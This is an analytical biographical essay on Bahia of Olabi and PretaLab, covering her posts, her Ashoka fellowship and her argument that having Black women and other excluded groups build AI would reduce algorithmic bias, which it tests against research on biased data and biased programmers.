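Bahia was very probably still co-executive director of Olabi in late 2026. She signed a letter to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee under that title on 17 August 2023, Ashoka's 2024 profile describes her and Agustini as running Olabi together, and nothing suggests that she has left since. Her most recently confirmed post is on the Scientific Committee of the Museu do Amanhã (Museum of Tomorrow), a science museum in Rio.

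### Posts outside Olabi

Museu do Amanhã named her as a committee member in the programme for an online course. According to the museum's *Women in Science and Innovation*, she was to open the course on 18 April 2026 with a lecture on science and technology from the perspective of gender and race. The course was for women who had a project or an idea for one. It had 80 places, 16 for each region of Brazil, and the museum reserved half of them for Black and mixed-race women. In a one-line introduction, the museum described Bahia as an entrepreneur and did not mention Olabi, but this is weak evidence that she had changed jobs.

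In 2020 she was also an associate researcher at the University of São Paulo's Center for Artificial Intelligence and in a Federal University of Rio de Janeiro group that studies the politics and economics of the media, according to Enap. The Rio group's subject is close to that of her 2013 paper with Ansel on who controls the media. The São Paulo center was new that year, and her place there shows that AI researchers were interested in her work before chatbots made the subject popular. Associate researchers need not be university staff, so the titles alone do not show how much research she did.

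It is unclear whether either affiliation continues. The biographical note in her later article on AI mentions only Olabi and PretaLab, and the museum's introduction omits both universities. Such notes are selective, but without newer evidence the affiliations are best treated as positions she held in 2020.

Bahia's letters to the Internet Steering Committee only expressed Olabi's interest in the committee's elections. The committee brings together government, companies, non-profit organisations and academics to set guidelines for the internet in Brazil. She was not a member in April 2023, when Barbosa and colleagues listed the committee's members in their collection on gender, race and diversity, and her name is not in their later list, in the fifth collection of the series.

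### The Ashoka fellowship

Ashoka elected Bahia a Fellow in 2024. It looks for people with a new idea for dealing with a social problem, and also judges their creativity, their record as entrepreneurs, their integrity and how far the idea could spread. Candidates are interviewed several times before its board decides. Bahia's election therefore means that experienced judges found PretaLab original and thought she could make it grow. They could have reached that view without anyone measuring what happened to PretaLab's students, so the fellowship should not count as separate evidence that the courses work.

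The judges were also choosing from a circle that Ashoka knew well, as it had already elected Agustini and the Observatório's co-founder. These ties do not mean Bahia was chosen as a favour, since people who had seen her work closely were well placed to recommend it, but they are a reason not to treat the fellowship as recognition from strangers.

The fellowship has also brought PretaLab support from the computer manufacturer Lenovo. In an article published with the company, Ashoka reports that Lenovo pays for part of Bahia's work at PretaLab through the two organisations' global partnership. Bahia argues in the article that large technology companies can make social problems worse and so "have the power and responsibility to be part of the solution". She says PretaLab will have succeeded when Black women work in every part of the industry, from making technology to leading companies, "in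 numbers that reflect society itself".

Ashoka cites a study by the Identities Institute of Brazil which found that "only 2% of black women hold leadership positions in technology companies". This probably means that Black women hold 2 per cent of those positions, but it could mean that 2 per cent of the Black women in such companies are leaders. In the same study, 70 per cent reported racial discrimination during their careers.

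### A book interview and a tribute

By 2021 Bahia's work had drawn academic interest abroad. Arriaga and Villar interviewed her for the second chapter of *Afro-Latinx Digital Connections*, their book on how people of African descent in Latin America and its diaspora use digital technology. They discussed the production of digital knowledge, innovation and "data autonomy", which roughly means that communities control information about themselves. The editors say her projects aim for social, political and digital autonomy at a time when people depend on data.

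Three years earlier, she had told Brasil de Fato that people produce data about their lives all the time, even when a pharmacy issues them a receipt, and had asked whom those data serve. Demanding this kind of autonomy is different from demanding jobs in technology. A Black engineer at a large company may earn a good salary and have some influence on its products, but this gives her neighbours in Maré no more say over what the company does with their data. PretaLab's courses and recruitment work mainly serve the demand for jobs, while Olabi's community laboratories, where people learn to make and adapt technology themselves, are closer to autonomy.

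Bahia's contribution to the Steering Committee's 2023 collection is a tribute to Biamichelle Miranda, followed by two of Miranda's talks, which Bahia edited. It opens the volume and is separate from the 18 articles that the organisers selected from 64 proposals. Miranda also wrote about public policy for trans people. Bahia took her title from Miranda's saying that she had one foot in technology and the other in the world. In her article on AI, Bahia calls for technologists who also have a foot in each.

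### Her argument about AI

*Artificial Inteligence & Inclusion* (the title is spelled that way) gives the fullest account of Bahia's views on AI. She wrote the article in 2022 or later, since it mentions a talk that Safiya Noble gave at a festival in Rio that year. Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is known for her work on how search engines present Black women. Her complaint resembles one that Ocimar Santos made to the Observatório a decade earlier, that searches for Rocinha turned up only crime.

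Following Noble, Bahia starts from the fact that AI systems find patterns in data about the past and use them to predict the future. If the data come from a society that treated Black people, women and the poor unfairly, the system will learn that unfairness and its predictions will help to repeat it. Bahia asks how anyone can create "a future that fits everyone" from such data. Researchers and activists in Brazil use the term "algorithmic racism" when automated systems reproduce racial inequality through their data, design or use.

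Bahia proposes two remedies. One is to educate developers differently, to produce more "philosopher engineers" and "sociologist developers" who understand the society their systems will act on. The other is to have Black people, women, non-binary people and residents of poor districts build AI as well as consume it. Bahia moves easily between the two, but they are separate, since engineers of any race or class can graduate with or without studying sociology.

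Bahia puts more weight on the second. She warns against treating excluded groups merely as a target audience, and writes that new narratives need new narrators, language that comes from her years in favela journalism. She cites PretaLab's database of more than 700 Black women working in various areas of technology as evidence that these narrators exist. She gives no date for the count, but the total is more useful than the 40 projects that PretaLab reported in 2017.

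The argument continues one she made in 2018, when she told Brasil de Fato that no technology is neutral because every app and social network comes from people with particular cultures and views of the world. She asked how the rest can be fully understood if everyone uses only things made by white middle-class men. She also asked what might change if Black, trans and disabled people developed technology, and admitted that Olabi still had "more questions than answers". She is more confident in the AI article, where she predicts that wider participation would lead to a new form of AI. The change is mostly in tone, since she gives no example of a system that turned out fairer because of who built it.

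In the article, Bahia also argues that AI is at an early stage, when people can still change its direction, and she wants schools, the press and film-makers to join the discussion. She has a point, because habits and standards are harder to change once an industry has settled on them. But she says almost nothing about who owns the systems, although ownership was central to her and Ansel's doubts about the internet in 2013. The same doubts apply to AI, since the most capable systems need more money and computing power than any community laboratory has, and a more varied staff does not by itself change what the owners want the product to do.

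### Do diverse developers make fairer technology?

The main difficulty is that Bahia traces the problem to data, while her preferred remedy is to change who makes the technology. For example, Brasil de Fato describes automated hiring tools that learn from large volumes of historical data and can reproduce old prejudices. If a company mostly hired white men for 20 years and trains a system to find applicants who resemble its successful employees, the system may favour white men whoever wrote the code. Deleting race from the records may not help, because an address or a school's name can reveal much the same information. In the 2023 collection, Oliveira and Cerqueira trace racial bias in algorithms to the structure of Brazilian society and its history of slavery, which a company cannot undo by changing its programmers. Bias can also come from how a system is used. Face recognition that was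 equally accurate for everyone would still burden Black residents more if the police used it mainly in favelas.

In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill and colleagues asked about 400 AI engineers to build systems that predicted people's performance in mathematics, and randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and knowledge of AI ethics. Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code than the others. This counts against the simplest version of Bahia's claim, that a developer's background is reflected in the product.

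Another finding from the experiment is closer to Bahia's emphasis on different worldviews. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from different groups gave better results. A mixed team may therefore do better than a uniform one even if none of its members is less biased than the rest. However, the researchers set the engineers' task, whereas in a company the most important decisions often come earlier, when someone chooses what to predict, which data to collect and whether to build the system.

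Background may matter most at those points and in testing. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, became interested in face-analysis software after a program failed to detect her face. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru showed that three commercial systems each made the most errors on women with darker skin. White researchers could have run the same test, but the companies had sold their products without fixing the problem. Buolamwini did not build those systems, so her case supports independent testing as much as diverse hiring.

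On this evidence, it is plausible that developers from excluded groups can help make technology fairer if they have the authority to decide what it does and how to test it, which is a weaker claim than Bahia's. Junior programmers rarely have that authority, so the shortage of Black women in leadership matters more to fairness than the total number of Black women in the industry. It would also be unfair to expect every Black developer to represent Black users. Bahia told Brasil de Fato that Black women are not all the same.

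Bahia can reasonably reply that technology jobs are often well paid, and that Black women should have a fair chance of getting them even if the software comes out the same. White men don't have to prove that hiring them makes code fairer. One PretaLab participant told Ashoka that the courses usually offered to women like her were in manicure, hairdressing and baking, which would keep them on the minimum wage. In 2022 Brasil de Fato cited a Brasscom estimate that Brazil was short of 24,000 technology professionals a year. Employers therefore had vacancies that trained women could have filled, though the shortage may have changed since.

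If access to work is the reason, the relevant results are jobs, pay and how long women stay. Ashoka reports that 42 per cent of the women who answered an impact survey had found a job they were interested in through PretaLab's network. This could mean they were hired, or only that they saw a vacancy they liked. Ashoka does not say how many women answered.
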